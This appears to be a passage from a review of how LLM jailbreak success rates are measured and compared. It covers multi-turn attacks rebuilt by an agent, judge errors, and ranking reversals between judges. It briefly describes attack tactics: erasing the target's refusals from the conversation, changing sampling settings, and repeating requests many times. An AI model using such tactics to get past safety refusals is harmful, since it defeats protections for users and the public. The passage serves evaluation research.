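Dou and Yang (2026) measured the gap more directly in *AJAR*. They rebuilt three multi-turn attacks with an AI agent running on DeepSeek V3.2 in control, then compared each with an existing version on the same 200 HarmBench requests, using Llama 3.1 8B as the target.

| Attack | Existing version | Success rate, existing version | Success rate, rebuilt version |
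|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | Original code | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| ActorAttack | Baseline implementation | 46.5% | 51.0% |
| Crescendo | PyRIT, a red-teaming framework | 87.5% | 91.0% |

Different versions of the same attack therefore differed by 3.5 to 11 points. For X-Teaming, 47 requests succeeded only with the rebuilt version and 25 only with the original. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of a real difference, though weaker than Dou and Yang's reported p-value of below 0.001 suggests. For Crescendo, the split was 22 to 15, which could easily be chance.

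Unlike the original, the rebuilt X-Teaming lets its agent delete a failed exchange from the conversation, so the target no longer sees its own refusal. The agent did this at least once in 36 of the 47 cases where only the rebuilt version succeeded. Dou and Yang don't name the original version's attacker model in their set-up description, so the two versions may also have used different attacker models.

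AJAR kept each attack's original instructions for judging success, and cautions against using its results to rank the attacks. OpenRT's results suggest this caution is warranted. Crescendo beat X-Teaming by 15 points in AJAR, but X-Teaming beat Crescendo on all 20 targets in OpenRT, which used a common judge. The targets and implementations also differed, so the judging instructions may not be the only cause of the reversal.

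### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They set two conditions for a valid comparison. First, the two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. Second, each rate must estimate its quantity accurately.

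Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first problem comes from a 2023 paper on Generation Exploitation, an attack that changes the settings controlling how a model samples its responses. Against Llama 2 13B, the paper reports a success rate of 89% for this attack, which had 392 responses per request to choose from, and 31% for GCG, which had only one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that the comparison would be more even if GCG could use 392 of the prompts it tried during its search.

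They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B and sampling 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2. They found at least one apparent success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best succeeded on 88% of the same requests to that model, and most succeeded on fewer than 60%. The two studies used different judges, and false positives accumulate over 50 tries, so some of the 83% may not be real. Even so, a method that makes 50 attempts should have to beat 50 repetitions of the plain request.

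The second condition can fail even when the same judge scores both methods or targets. Suppose two targets each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first target, it catches 90% of the harmful answers but wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so it reports a success rate of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so it reports 46%. The second target appears safer only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on it.

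Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The researchers recommend checking the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method. Their argument is about comparisons, so it doesn't weaken a finding that a particular prompt jailbreaks a particular model.

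### Do different judges produce the same ranking?

Sometimes a change of judge reverses the order. Chouldechova and colleagues take an example from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion:

| Judge | Success against Claude Haiku | Success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

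Haiku appears safer than Sonnet when judged by the rules, but less safe when judged by ChatGPT. Most of the change comes from Haiku, whose figure rises by 40 points.

The ranking of attack methods can also depend on the judge. In the main AutoDAN-Turbo experiment, PAIR had a higher average success rate than a version of GCG by HarmBench's classifier (22.8% against 18.6%), but a lower average StrongREJECT score (0.09 against 0.11). Both results could be correct, since only StrongREJECT considers the quality of an answer. AutoDAN-Turbo ranked first and Rainbow Teaming second on both measures.

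*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence that rankings tend to stay much the same when the judge changes. It compares two judges on responses from 79 models to the same 493 prompts. One judge counts a response as a jailbreak if it is at least 10 characters long and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. The other is GPT-4o-mini.

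The average success rate was 51.3% by the keyword rule and 22.6% by GPT-4o-mini, but the models ranked similarly under both judges, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87 (1 means identical rankings). The two rates for each model differed by 28.8 points on average, almost exactly the difference between the overall averages, so the keyword rule must have given the higher rate for nearly every model.

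A correlation of 0.87 allows reversals like the one between Haiku and Sonnet. If the two sets of success rates roughly follow a bivariate normal distribution, about one pair of models in six would change order when the judge changed. Most of these pairs would have similar success rates, so the order of two targets is more likely to stay the same under a different judge when the gap between them is large.

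Helm and colleagues ranked targets, not attack methods, and used a fixed set of prompts. The rankings might agree less closely in a pipeline such as PAIR or TAP, where the in-loop judge affects the prompts.
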